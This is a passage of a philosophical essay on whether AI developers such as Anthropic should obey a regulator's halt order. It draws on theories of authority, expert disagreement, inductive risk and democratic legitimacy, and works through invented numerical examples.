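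A useful way to check a claim that the regulator made a mistake is to ask whether someone who shares the regulator's fears would agree. An outside expert who thinks the model is dangerous would agree at once that the order cites the wrong version, but not that the test was contrived, because that is part of her dispute with the company's scientists.

By this standard, Anthropic did not identify a clear mistake in the June directive, since its objections concerned how much the jailbreak mattered. The company also had little to check, because the letter did not specify the danger. An order without reasons may rest on a glaring mistake that nobody outside the department can see. A regulator that expects companies to obey except when it is clearly wrong should therefore publish its reasoning.

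### Whether pre-emption is irrational

Hurd's case against pre-emption begins with a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. If she waits only because the light is red, she seems to act against every good reason she has.

Raz lets the driver think about those reasons, but Hurd doubts that this helps. She argues that thinking about reasons one may not act on is pointless, and also risky, because they may prove tempting. Once the reasons against the order are excluded, the subject need not consider the reasons for it either, and the only reason left to obey is that someone gave the order. If that were enough to make an action rational, it would be rational to stand on one's head or fly a kamikaze mission on command. So if obeying is rational, something more than the order must make it so.

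A follower of Raz would answer that only a legitimate authority's orders count, and only those within its powers. Such an authority leads people to act better in the long run than they would on their own judgment, which answers the example of the kamikaze mission. Hurd asks how people could know they are dealing with such an authority. She thinks they would have to work out the right answer themselves in every case and compare it with the authority's, which is the work obedience was supposed to spare them. A trial period would not be enough, because the comparison has to continue for as long as the authority's claim does. She also uses Raz's example of a sum against him. A calculator might go wrong only on long sums with large numbers. It would never make a clear mistake, and an owner who checked it only on easy sums would never discover the fault.

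This view asks too much of the people who obey. A company can record its own verdict on each model, comply with the regulator's order, and compare both verdicts with later evidence. Thinking about the merits is useful if it helps the company track whose verdicts prove right. The company doesn't need to check every case, just as the owner of a calculator doesn't need to recheck every sum, and a sample of hard cases would be enough.

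Still, the calculator is a good analogy for how an AI regulator might fail. Officials may judge familiar dangers well and new ones badly, and the new ones are much of the reason for having a regulator. The regulator's track record will also be incomplete, because harm may expose a dangerous model it approved, but nobody will see that a model it halted would have been safe.

Hurd raises a related problem, that a person given an order may not know which reasons it excludes. When a mother tells her son to take an umbrella, his embarrassment is presumably no longer a reason to leave it behind, but the fact that it belongs to someone else might still be, and he can't tell from the command. Hurd argues that to find out, he would have to work out which of his reasons usually mislead him, and that this takes more deliberation than he faced before the command. A regulator can avoid much of this problem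 by listing what it took into account, so that the company knows which of its reasons still count.

Hurd is more persuasive about an example Raz used to show that people sometimes have reason not to act on their own assessment. A tired businessman has until the end of the evening to accept a risky offer, and turns it down because he does not trust his judgement. Hurd replies that his tiredness is evidence that he may have misjudged the offer, to be weighed with the rest of his evidence. A laboratory hurrying towards a launch date is in much the same position. If Hurd is right, a halt order is one more piece of evidence that the laboratory may have made a mistake, and the laboratory's own evidence could outweigh it if strong enough.

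### A good regulator that nobody can recognise

Raz agreed that subjects need some way of telling whom to obey. Under his knowability condition, a body has authority only if its subjects can know that it satisfies both the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. He thought that people without trustworthy beliefs about this would obey the right body only haphazardly. The condition concerns what people could discover by reasonable inquiry, so a company cannot escape a regulator's authority by refusing to look at the regulator's record. Raz expected people to inquire further when more was at stake.

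A regulator could therefore pass those two tests and still lack authority. If it judged releases better than any developer does but kept all its evaluations secret, every developer would do better to obey it, but none could find that out. On Raz's account, developers would have no duty to obey, though the officials might still be justified in enforcing their orders to protect strangers.

The regulator that issued the halt order is close to this position, but independent examiners could test its ability to evaluate models. They could give it a batch of models, some harmless and some with a dangerous capability that the examiners had built in and hidden.

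A few such tests might be enough. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a developer that saw a 50% chance that the regulator was uninformative did better to rely on its own tests. With the same figures and a harm of 100, it would do better to obey once it was more than about 58% confident that the regulator was competent. A competent regulator in the example finds 90% of dangerous models, and an uninformative one halts 40% of them by chance. If the regulator found one hidden danger, the developer's confidence would therefore rise from 50% to 69%, and three in a row would raise it to 92%. The examiners would need to include harmless models too, because a regulator that halted everything would find every danger. They could hide only dangers they knew how to build, so a regulator might pass the tests and still be unable to detect a new kind.

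Placani thinks the knowability condition is harder to meet than Raz allowed. In her first objection, she distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it. People accept a claim when they think they are justified in acting as if it were true. A scientist, for example, may work with a theory without believing it. If a company would do better by treating the regulator's orders as binding, it has a reason to act as if the regulator were legitimate. Placani denies that this gives the company a reason to believe that the regulator is legitimate.

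This objection does little to weaken the case for the halt order, because the regulator needs the company to hold back the model, and acceptance achieves that. Raz could also reply that passing his tests is most of what makes a regulator legitimate, so evidence that it passes them is evidence of its legitimacy, though he did not think passing them was always sufficient. Placani's point is stronger when a regulator turns out to have been incompetent. She follows the philosopher Ulrike Heuer in holding that a false belief can explain an action, and sometimes excuse it, but cannot justify it, so a company that had obeyed such a regulator in good faith would have an excuse.

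Placani also argues that people may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz conceded that in such cases it is undetermined whether someone is subject to authority, and he called this result uncomfortable. The problem is more serious for the small developer of open models than for the large laboratory, and more evidence about the model's dangers might not help the small developer's founders make the comparison.

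Her most serious objection for cases where experts disagree concerns Raz's idea of "right reason". He said authorities help people conform to it, but did not fully explain what it is or how anyone could recognise it. A company needs a standard of success to check whether a regulator has done what it claimed to do, and people with different values will use different standards. Suppose a halt kept a useful system from patients for four weeks and removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major attack. The company and the regulator could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the halt was a success. If they also dispute the one-in-a-thousand estimate, the company can hardly tell whether the regulator is incompetent or has a different view of what matters.

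Hidden dangers in test models would not settle that. A regulator is more likely to meet the knowability condition on a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, than on whether the public should tolerate the risk.

### How a non-expert can choose between experts

Most people with an opinion about the halt order cannot examine the model, so they have to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, the number of experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

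Non-experts often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thought they might notice which experts answer objections and which avoid them. Lay people can follow parts of the argument about AI, such as a demonstration of a jailbreak or why it matters that a company tested its model only in English. They cannot easily judge whether a technique that works in a laboratory would work against a real power grid. A careful scientist who keeps qualifying her claims may also lose a debate to a fluent one who is wrong, so skill in debate is an uncertain guide to knowledge.

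The number of people who hold a view is easily misused as evidence for it. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's view gains no further evidence for it by learning that a thousand followers agree, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that an expert calls a model dangerous 70% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't. One such warning multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, from 1:9 to about 1:3.9, which raises the probability from 10% to 21%. Five independent warnings multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, and raise the probability to 88%. If all five experts are repeating the result of a single test, the probability is still 21%. If they rely on two independent tests between them, the probability is 38%.

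Many AI experts read the same company reports and run the same public tests, and outsiders may see a new model only on terms set by its developer. Fifty people who sign an open letter may therefore be relying on just three investigations. Counting the signatories is less useful than asking how many of them examined the model and whether they did so in different ways.

Credentials help non-experts identify experts when people agree on what the relevant field is. A distinguished record in machine learning shows that someone can build models, but predicting how criminals would use them takes other knowledge, which a police officer or network engineer may have. No established exam certifies people to forecast AI catastrophes. A non-expert who looks for a respected body to tell her who is qualified may find that experts disagree about that too.

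A developer and the employees who own its shares gain from a release, but both sides of a dispute usually have interests at stake. Researchers who study catastrophic risk may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened, and a large company may welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, as when a company reports a serious flaw in its own product, although a company's claim that its product is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising.

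Goldman put particular weight on track records, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert could make. A lay person who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day predicted. She can similarly check an expert's written prediction of what a new AI model would be able to do.

Predictions of disaster are much harder to score. If one expert puts the chance of disaster from each release at one in 50 and another puts it at one in 100,000, both expect the next release to pass without incident, so an uneventful release does little to show who is right. It would take about 150 uneventful releases, all similar and independent, before the record favoured the optimist by 20 to one. A single disaster would favour the pessimist by 2,000 to one. A non-expert who relies on the record may therefore learn quickly only if the pessimist is right, and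 then only through a disaster. The models also change, so the hundredth release may be weak evidence about the next.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks if the friends are usually about equally reliable, each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as roughly equally likely.

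In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that people should not favour their own answers merely because they are their own. If they could, someone could go through a series of disagreements and conclude that she was the better judge without checking who was right in any of them. Similarly, a laboratory that counted every disputed halt as the regulator's error would soon have a long list of errors, but the list would be no evidence that the regulator was the worse judge.

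Thomas Kelly thinks people should sometimes keep their view when others disagree. If two friends add up the same bill and only one does it correctly, the figures support that friend's answer, and splitting the difference ignores that support. Kelly counts both the original evidence and the disagreement, so the person who reasoned well may not have to change their view as much. He may be right about what the evidence supports, but the friend who made the mistake can feel just as sure, so a company that disagrees with a regulator cannot apply his advice until it knows whether its own reasoning is the sound one.

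Christensen allows an exception for absurd answers. If the friend says that a share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, one may reasonably conclude that the friend has made a mistake. This is much like Raz's exception for clear mistakes.

Disputes about AI rarely resemble the restaurant bill case, because the developer and the regulator have different evidence and may not regard each other as equals. Elga noticed that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so neither had reason to think the other a reliable judge of the subject in the first place. In the same way, a scientist who thinks that language models merely imitate reasoning will probably reject much else that an alarmed colleague believes about them, which gives him less reason to move toward her view. This helps to explain how intelligent people can go on disagreeing without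 being obviously irrational, although a crank could use the same argument to dismiss everyone who disagrees with him.

Whether Christensen or Kelly is right may hardly matter for the decision about the model. With the costs assumed earlier, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 500. Suppose the company's scientists put the chance at one in 1,000 and the regulator puts it at one in 50. If the scientists move just over a twentieth of the way towards the regulator's figure, their estimate rises above one in 500 and they should wait. Christensen would have peers move about halfway. Even on Kelly's view, the scientists would have to give the regulator's estimate almost no weight to justify a launch.

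This arithmetic gives a great deal of power to the adviser with the highest estimate of the risk. If someone put the chance of disaster at one in two, the scientists would pass the threshold by moving 0.2% of the way towards that estimate. So it matters whose estimates they take seriously at all, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence help more with that decision than any rule for compromising between estimates.

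### Letting an expert's belief replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's theory from action to belief. She thinks people should let an expert's belief replace their own reasons on a question, rather than add it to them, if they conscientiously judge that adopting it is more likely to get them to the truth than working out the answer themselves.

The attraction of deferring to an expert is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who always agrees with the expert is also right 90% of the time. Someone who overrules the expert on a fifth of the questions, on hunches unrelated to the truth, is right only 74% of the time. But someone who overruled the expert only when she knew something the expert didn't might do better than 90%.

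Jennifer Lackey, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), objects that people are left defenceless if an authority's word replaces their own reasons. Suppose a trusted religious leader tells a follower that abusing someone is permissible. On the replacement view, his word replaces everything she knows to the contrary. A defender of that view might answer that such an outrageous statement shows the leader is no authority, but Lackey replies that the follower can see it is outrageous only by using the reasons she was supposed to have set aside. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose word may be very strong evidence but still has to be weighed with the other evidence.

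Lackey seems right about belief, at least in a contested science. An industry, or politicians with a grudge against one company, may gain influence over a regulator, and outsiders are more likely to notice if they keep thinking for themselves. Her objection is weaker against Raz's account, in which people keep their own reasons and only refrain from acting on some of them. A regulator can keep a model off the market without anyone's agreement. If it also persuaded everyone to stop forming their own views about the model, it would lose the people best placed to catch its mistakes.

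### The developer, the outside scientist and the citizen

The developer has the strongest grounds for disbelieving the regulator, because it has months of private evidence. It should first ask whether that evidence would have looked any different if the model were dangerous. For example, months of trouble-free use by its own staff show very little about what a criminal could do with the model. It should then share as much of the evidence as it can with the regulator. If officials see all of it and are still unconvinced, the developer should become somewhat less confident in its own judgment, because its case has failed to persuade people who are under no pressure to launch.

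The scientists can rationally remain unconvinced because some evidence is hard to share, such as an engineer's feel for how a model behaves. They can say so, and the company can appeal. But if the regulator has authority, they may not release the model unless the regulator is clearly mistaken. If the company has inquired seriously and still cannot tell whether the regulator is any good, then on Raz's theory the order gives it no duty to obey. It would still have to consider the penalties and what it owes to strangers, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that it should often wait anyway.

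An outside scientist has received no order from the regulator, so she only has to decide what to believe and what to say. She may reasonably move towards her colleagues' view in private, but she should report her own test results without that adjustment. If every scientist adjusted before speaking, the public would learn little more from many scientists than from one. Her dissent is most useful when she has used a different method or had different access to the model. She should say which, because non-experts cannot otherwise know how much her agreement or disagreement adds to the evidence.

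A citizen can seldom form a reliable view of the model. She can reasonably suspend judgement about the danger and still judge the regulator by whether it publishes its reasons, answers its critics and submits to tests that it might fail. If most independent investigators agree with the regulator, she has good reason to believe it and no special reason to trust her own impression from everyday use of the model. But the halt order also depends on how much danger strangers should have to bear for a useful product. No technical qualification makes the officials or the company's scientists better judges of that than she is, and she can reject their answer without disputing their facts.

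## The political argument over whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Under Raz's service conception, a company should obey a regulator if it would do better by obeying than by judging for itself. Many political philosophers think a right to rule requires much more than this. They argue that people can be well worth listening to and still have no right to give orders.

### Good guidance without the power to command

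Stephen Darwall and several other critics object that Raz's test gives authority to anyone whose guidance is good enough. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, mentions financial advisers, personal trainers and cooking instructors as people to whom the test seems to give authority wrongly. Suppose a financial adviser invests so much better than her client that he would do best to follow her instructions exactly. If he ignores them and buys a boat, he is foolish, and she can tell him so. But he has not broken a duty to obey her, because she had no power to impose one.

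Raz could reply that his independence condition protects people's choices about their own savings. This works for the boat but less well for a choice between two index funds, which hardly anyone cares to make for himself, because the adviser cannot give orders about that either. Adams argues more simply that nobody has authority over a person unless that person is already under a duty serious enough to override his right to run his own life. The client has no duty to retire rich, so the adviser can give him advice but not orders.

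Unlike the client, a developer that receives a halt order already has a duty not to endanger strangers. Darwall's objection would be strong against a regulator that told the company how to invest its profits, but it is much weaker against an order that protects other people.

Raz's critics, including Thomas Christiano, have also asked about wicked authorities. Suppose George is forced to work in a Nazi factory, and his foreman, who knows the machines well, gives orders that keep the workers from injuring one another. George has a duty not to injure his fellow workers, and he will fulfil it better if he obeys. Raz's test therefore seems to give the foreman authority over him.

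Raz has a partial answer. The foreman wants to keep up production, and George's most important reasons are for hindering it, so most of the foreman's orders fail both the dependence thesis and the normal justification thesis. George should still follow the safety orders, but it is odd to say that the foreman has therefore acquired a right to command him. A more natural explanation is that George owes care to the other workers and the orders happen to show him how to take it. Similarly, if a regulator tests models well but chooses its targets to please a minister, a company should take the test results seriously but can still deny that it has a duty to obey.

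Adams's theory explains what is wrong with the foreman. Someone who obeys an order entrusts his interests to the person who gives it, so Adams adds two conditions that this person must meet. She must accept responsibility for what happens when others obey her, and she must be trustworthy, meaning competent and committed to the right reasons. In Adams's example, two hikers far from help come across badly injured strangers. If one hiker is a doctor, the other has to do what she says. But if the doctor mainly wants to study hiking injuries, her companion should check each instruction before following it.

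For a public body, Adams looks for these qualities in the design of the institution rather than the character of its staff. Laws can restrict the reasons officials may act on, and governments show they accept responsibility partly by stating their reasons and keeping their accountability strong and public. The unexplained June letter to Anthropic does badly by this standard. A regulator would do better by naming the official responsible for a halt, stating what that official feared, and publishing what the testers found, even when they found nothing.

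Adams holds that a serious duty, better judgement, acceptance of responsibility and trustworthiness are together enough for authority. The doctor does not have to be appointed to have this authority. So a private laboratory that tested models very well, cared about public safety and took responsibility for its verdicts would apparently have the power to forbid releases. Adams can answer that the doctor's authority lasts an afternoon, while a standing power over an industry needs a much stronger justification, including safeguards that a private laboratory lacks. That is plausible, but the justification then rests mostly on the safeguards, which consist largely of being answerable to the public.

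David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* explains that, for Estlund, a state is legitimate when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. He uses "authority" for the further power to create duties. The hiking doctor is an awkward case for him because her knowledge seems to put her in charge, but nobody on the hike doubts that she is a doctor. When people reasonably dispute who the experts are, as they do over the halt order, an official who demands obedience because she knows best relies on a claim her subjects have good grounds to reject.

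### Whether companies have agreed to obey

Consent is the traditional way for an adviser to gain authority. Adams thinks it can create the necessary duty, so a developer that contracted not to release its models until a named laboratory cleared them would have given that laboratory authority. Raz treated consent as secondary because he thought people should agree to obey only someone who already deserves obedience. The contract seems to matter more than Raz allowed, because without it the laboratory would be only an adviser.

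A regulator also gives orders to companies that never expressly agreed to its authority. John Locke argued that people consent tacitly by continuing to live in a country. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship against his will does not consent to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea, an analogy retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tacit consent is somewhat more believable for a frontier company, which chose where to set up and has lawyers who knew the law. But a company whose staff and data centres are all in one country may find it nearly as hard to leave as Hume's passenger did.

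Lea Brilmayer raises a harder objection, that silence counts as agreement only if the person making the proposal has the standing to make it. When the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody speaks, the silence counts as agreement, but it would not if a window washer interrupted with the same proposal. A new regulator still has to establish that it has this standing.

### Democracy and the problem of losers

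Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's main test of legitimacy is the wrong one, at least for democracies, because it judges an authority by the content of its directives. People judge a doctor or a guitar teacher this way, and a patient hardly minds whether the doctor read the research herself or telephoned a colleague. But people care how their government reaches its decisions, and often object to a decision made in secret even when it was a good one.

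Hershovitz argues that people should care about having a say in government, partly because governments shape their lives and taking part gives them more control over how they live. Moral experts, if they exist at all, are also harder to identify than medical ones, so nobody generally has a better claim than anyone else to make a moral decision that affects everybody. One such decision is how much danger strangers should bear for the sake of a useful product.

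On this view, a fair procedure can bind people who still think the result is wrong. When citizens need a common rule but will not agree on one, they treat one another as equals by giving everyone a say and then abiding by the outcome. Someone who obeys only the laws she voted for claims more say than her neighbours have. So a company that argued against a testing law and lost would have a reason to comply even if it still believes the law is foolish, and that reason would not depend on the regulator's skill.

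Hershovitz calls the position of people who are outvoted the "problem of losers". He does not claim to have solved it, and he leaves open whether the losers have bound themselves and how far their obligation extends. Frontier companies are unusual losers because they have no vote, but their owners and employees do, and Hershovitz counts lobbying as a form of participation. A large developer can put its case to legislators far more effectively than most of the people who would suffer if its model helped criminals.

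A follower of Raz might try to fit these points into his theory by arguing that people have a reason to treat their fellow citizens as equals, and may conform to it better by accepting democratic decisions. Democratic laws would then pass Raz's own test. This keeps the wording of the theory, but the regulator's authority now comes mostly from the fairness of the vote. Raz's original idea is more useful as a limit on democratic authority. If a fair vote put incompetent people in charge of testing, companies would have little reason to trust the test results, and Hershovitz himself allows that a theory of legitimacy could include standards for both procedure and substance.

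Nobody elects the officials who write halt orders, so the usual justification for their authority is that elected legislators delegated it. The legislators decide which harms count, what officials may order and for how long, and who can appeal. The officials apply those decisions to particular models, and the legislators can overrule them or change the law. Anthropic asked for something like this in June when it called for a statutory process. An elected president headed the government that sent the letter, which gave the letter some democratic legitimacy. But winning an election does not settle what evidence justifies stopping a product, and the public could not contest reasons it had not seen.

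Delegation from a national legislature gives people abroad no say. The foreign nationals whom the June letter shut out had none in that decision, and people in other countries have none when a government permits a release that could harm them. Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, thinks philosophers have put too much weight on democracy, because global problems seem to need political authority and democratic global institutions are unlikely to appear soon. He proposes a view of legitimacy that would allow for "global service authorities". An international body that tested frontier models might be one. The objections about advisers and foremen would apply to it too, and its defenders would have to show that it was accountable in some other way.

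### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

A majority can use a fair vote to force its beliefs on everyone else. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* describes a widespread view that, because political power involves coercion, its use must be justifiable in principle to every individual. Philosophers call this requirement public justification. In its usual form, a state must defend coercion with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

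Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply the idea to AI. They write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. They think nobody can justify the published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so they want governments to reject policies that depend on those estimates, especially restrictions on AI development. One of their examples is limits on open models, where a government would have to ask the people who benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

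Narayanan and Kapoor say that explaining a policy matters especially when it is costly and some people bear much more of the cost than others. They think satisfying every reasonable person is less important for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. They also favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A duty to report incidents would easily meet that standard, but an indefinite ban on training large models would not. The halt order is somewhere in between, because it costs one company a great deal but only for a while. Its defenders also don't need to forecast extinction, because the order addresses cyberattacks, which people have long experience of.

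Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He imagines scientists who tell the head of an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm, but who cannot say how likely this is. He thinks it would be absurd for the agency to do nothing until they can. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's starting principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate a great deal of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. Tokson grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater, and that the lost benefits of AI might outweigh the harms avoided, but he argues that uncertainty alone is not enough to rule out regulation.

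Tokson is right about the strict form of the principle. Fjørtoft (2023) notes in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate. If a state could restrict only what no reasonable person thought safe, one respectable agency's finding that glyphosate was safe would stop every other government from restricting it. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the strict form, since they relax the principle when less is at stake. Tokson's examples show that governments may act on disputed beliefs, but not how strong the justification must be when more is at stake.

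John Rawls, whose work shaped this tradition, let citizens appeal to the conclusions of science when these were not controversial, which helps little when scientists disagree. A regulator can make a stronger case by appealing to the disagreement itself. A company scientist who puts the chance of disaster at one in 100,000 rejects an estimate of one in 50, but she may still accept that when qualified people who have examined a model differ this widely about a serious harm to strangers, someone other than the developer should examine it before launch. This argument supports a few weeks of testing much better than a few years of prohibition, because the longer a halt lasts, the more its justification depends on the one-in-50 estimate being true. The argument also requires a standard for who counts as qualified, because without one a few alarmed professors could delay any product they disliked.

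If the regulator does nothing, the company launches, and people who depend on the power grid bear whatever danger there is because officials acted as though it were small. Those people can also reasonably reject the belief that the danger is small, and they cannot opt out of the risk. The state is involved in the launch too, because its police would remove protesters who blocked the data centre, and its courts decide whether victims can sue. If citizens may veto any policy that depends on a belief they can reasonably reject, they can veto both the halt and the launch, so the principle gives no guidance.

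Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this result by placing the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom, so they leave the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger outside their discussion. There is a good case for some presumption of this kind. Without one, people could get almost anything banned by imagining a harm. A halt order is also a direct use of state power against a named company, whereas criminals would carry out an attack. But a presumption in favour of liberty is most convincing when the person taking a risk is the one who will suffer from it. Here it protects the company's freedom to launch at the expense of other people's safety, so it is better used to decide close cases than to dismiss half of the evidence.

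Narayanan and Kapoor also make the disputed claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to argue for it in a later essay. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it.

### Choosing the best worst case

Tokson thinks governments should use a rule called maximin when a new technology is uncertain and carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, they choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. With the invented figures used earlier, the worst result of releasing the model is a disaster that costs $100 billion, and the worst result of waiting is a delay that costs $200 million, so a regulator following maximin would wait.

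An official who uses this rule doesn't need a probability, which is convenient when experts cannot agree on one. But she would also wait if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Tokson includes the word "nontrivial" to prevent this, but somebody has to decide what it means. If officials count one in 10,000 as nontrivial, they will impose a delay that costs $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit analysis can turn into Pascal's wager, in which a terrible enough outcome justifies any precaution, however unlikely the outcome is. Maximin is more exposed to this problem than cost-benefit analysis because it doesn't give a disaster less weight when its probability is small.

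Maximin's recommendation also depends on which disasters officials think of. The halted model might have found a flaw in the power grid's software that attackers using another model find first. The worst result of waiting is then also a $100 billion disaster, plus the cost of the delay, so maximin favours release. Both stories are plausible, and a lobbyist on either side could supply one. Maximin works best for measures that have no plausible catastrophe of their own, such as short tests, incident reports and security requirements. California's SB 1047, which Tokson supported and called a small step, would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers.

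A more careful version keeps the probabilities but allows for a range of them. The regulator calculates the expected cost of each option under every credible estimate and chooses the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. If credible estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 50, the worst expected cost of release is $2 billion, compared with $200 million for waiting, so the regulator blocks release. If testing lowers the highest credible estimate to one in 1,000, the worst expected cost of release falls to $100 million and the regulator should allow it. Under plain maximin, the regulator might never allow release, because no test can show that a disaster is impossible. This version seems better suited to a halt order, although someone still has to decide which estimates are credible.

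### How much evidence is enough

Democratic delegation assumes that legislators can choose the values and leave the facts to experts. Philosophers of science challenge this assumption with the argument from inductive risk. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists can be wrong whether they accept or reject it. If a mistake would hurt people, they need to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be before deciding how much evidence is enough.

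Suppose the outside testers give the halted model ten simulated cyberattacks to carry out. A harmless model completes each attack 10% of the time by luck, and a dangerous model completes each one 40% of the time. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous. These figures are all invented. The testers have to choose how many successes are enough to call a model dangerous.

| Testers call a model dangerous if it completes | Harmless models they halt | Dangerous models they miss | Best choice if missing a dangerous model is |
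|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more attacks | 26% | 5% | 20 times as bad as halting a harmless one |
| 3 or more attacks | 7% | 17% | 4 times as bad |
| 4 or more attacks | 1% | 38% | equally bad |

If the model completes three attacks, testers who think a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless delay will report that it is dangerous, while those who think the two mistakes are equally bad will report that it is safe. Both groups have seen the same results and done the arithmetic correctly. Testing more attacks would reduce both kinds of mistake, but with a fixed amount of evidence, testers can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

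The traditional defence of value-free science is that testers can report three successes out of ten and the resulting probability of danger, without labelling the model, and leave the decision to officials. This is good practice, but limited. Fjørtoft, following the philosopher Heather Douglas and others, points out that scientists can be unsure about their own uncertainty and face similar choices throughout their work. The testers have to decide whether to count an attack that failed because of a dropped connection, how many hours to spend trying to get the model to succeed, and whether the simulated network is realistic enough. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely, and the officials who receive the final probability may never hear about these choices.

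In Douglas's account, values help to settle how much evidence a scientist should demand, but they are not evidence themselves. A regulator may ask for stronger proof of safety because a blackout would kill people, but its staff's dislike of a company is no reason to conclude that the company's model is dangerous.

### What unelected officials owe the public

Agencies often defend their independence by saying that they are purely technical. The European Commission, for example, wrote in 2002 that independent agencies reach decisions through technical evaluations free of political considerations. Fjørtoft argues that no agency can truthfully claim to be purely technical, because its experts have to make choices like those of the testers. He proposes a sliding standard rather than a takeover by politicians. Under this standard, an agency needs more democratic input into its values as its inductive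 risk rises, which depends on how uncertain its knowledge is and how much harm its mistakes would do.

An agency with reliable science and a narrow task may need little more than openness about its value judgements to justify its power. Central banks need more justification than economists used to think. According to one influential theory, a bank can aim for very low inflation without any lasting effect on employment, so making banks independent seemed to have no downside. Fjørtoft cites an estimate by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller that, if the theory is wrong, a target of zero inflation would put 2.3 million Americans out of work and cost the country more than $400 billion a year. Frontex, the European border agency, is among the agencies that need the most justification, because migration is very hard to predict and the agency's mistakes harm vulnerable people. Fjørtoft thinks that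 its claims to neutral expertise cannot justify its power.

A regulator that can halt frontier models would be close to Frontex on this scale, because its knowledge is uncertain and it could do serious harm either by halting a model wrongly or by failing to halt a dangerous one. The standard also depends on the agency's powers. An institute that only publishes test results needs less democratic input than one that can stop a launch, even if the same people run the same tests.

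Fjørtoft argues that an agency can be independent without being value-free. He wants public values to guide how experts weigh mistakes, but not what they conclude about the facts. This is his reply to the possible objection that the public should be kept out when the consequences are serious, just as a question of nuclear engineering should not be settled by referendum. With the simulated attacks, a legislature or a panel of citizens would decide how many needless delays to accept to avoid one missed danger, and the testers would work out the cut-off. Officials could then explain to a company why three successes were enough to halt its model.

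The panel's task would be difficult. Fjørtoft borrows from the philosopher Andrew Schroeder the idea that experts should use the values of the public and its representatives, found through surveys or deliberative forums and corrected for prejudice and factual mistakes. Schroeder thinks experts could often get close to this fairly easily. But people who hear that an AI disaster could be anything from a nuisance to a national blackout will struggle to say how many delays they would accept to prevent one, and they may well disagree with one another. Legislators who use Fjørtoft's scale to design a new regulator will also need to judge how uncertain and dangerous the technology is, which the experts themselves dispute. Fjørtoft answers that he meant the scale for assessing institutions, not for guiding politicians, and leaves the design of the mechanisms to others.

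The methods meant to make technology regulation work can also make a regulator's authority harder to justify. Moss, in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* (2025), describes a common belief that digital regulators should be agile, adaptive and collaborative. Agile regulators act before the evidence is complete. Adaptive ones revise their approach as the technology changes, and so move away from the law that elected politicians passed. Collaborative ones work closely with the companies they oversee, which makes it easier for those companies to capture them. Each habit is useful in frontier AI, where officials may have days to react to a launch and may need the developer's help to test its model. But a regulator with all three could issue orders that no legislator foresaw, on thin evidence, after private conversations with the industry.

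Moss wants regulators to justify their decisions to the public and give people real opportunities to question and change the reasons. Publishing a technical report is not enough if hardly anyone can understand it, or if it leaves out the trade-offs behind the decision. He does not think politicians should simply take more of the decisions themselves, because they usually lack the expertise and because much digital regulation affects speech, over which governments should not have too much control.

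Drawing on the philosopher Rainer Forst, Moss suggests that people are more likely to accept a decision they disagree with under four conditions: someone has explained the reasons, most other people support it, nobody could reasonably reject it on moral grounds, and it can be reopened later. A regulator can do a lot to meet the first and last conditions. It could publish its reasons for a halt, except for details that would help attackers, and give the order an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify it again using whatever the tests had shown.

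Moss also discusses citizens' juries, whose members are chosen partly at random and have time to question experts. He raises the concern that a jury that made the decisions itself would not be accountable to everyone else. It would also be far too slow to judge a model due out next week. A jury could be more useful before any particular launch, by advising the legislature on how many harmless models it is worth holding back to stop a dangerous one.

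## What surveys and forecasts show about disagreement among AI experts

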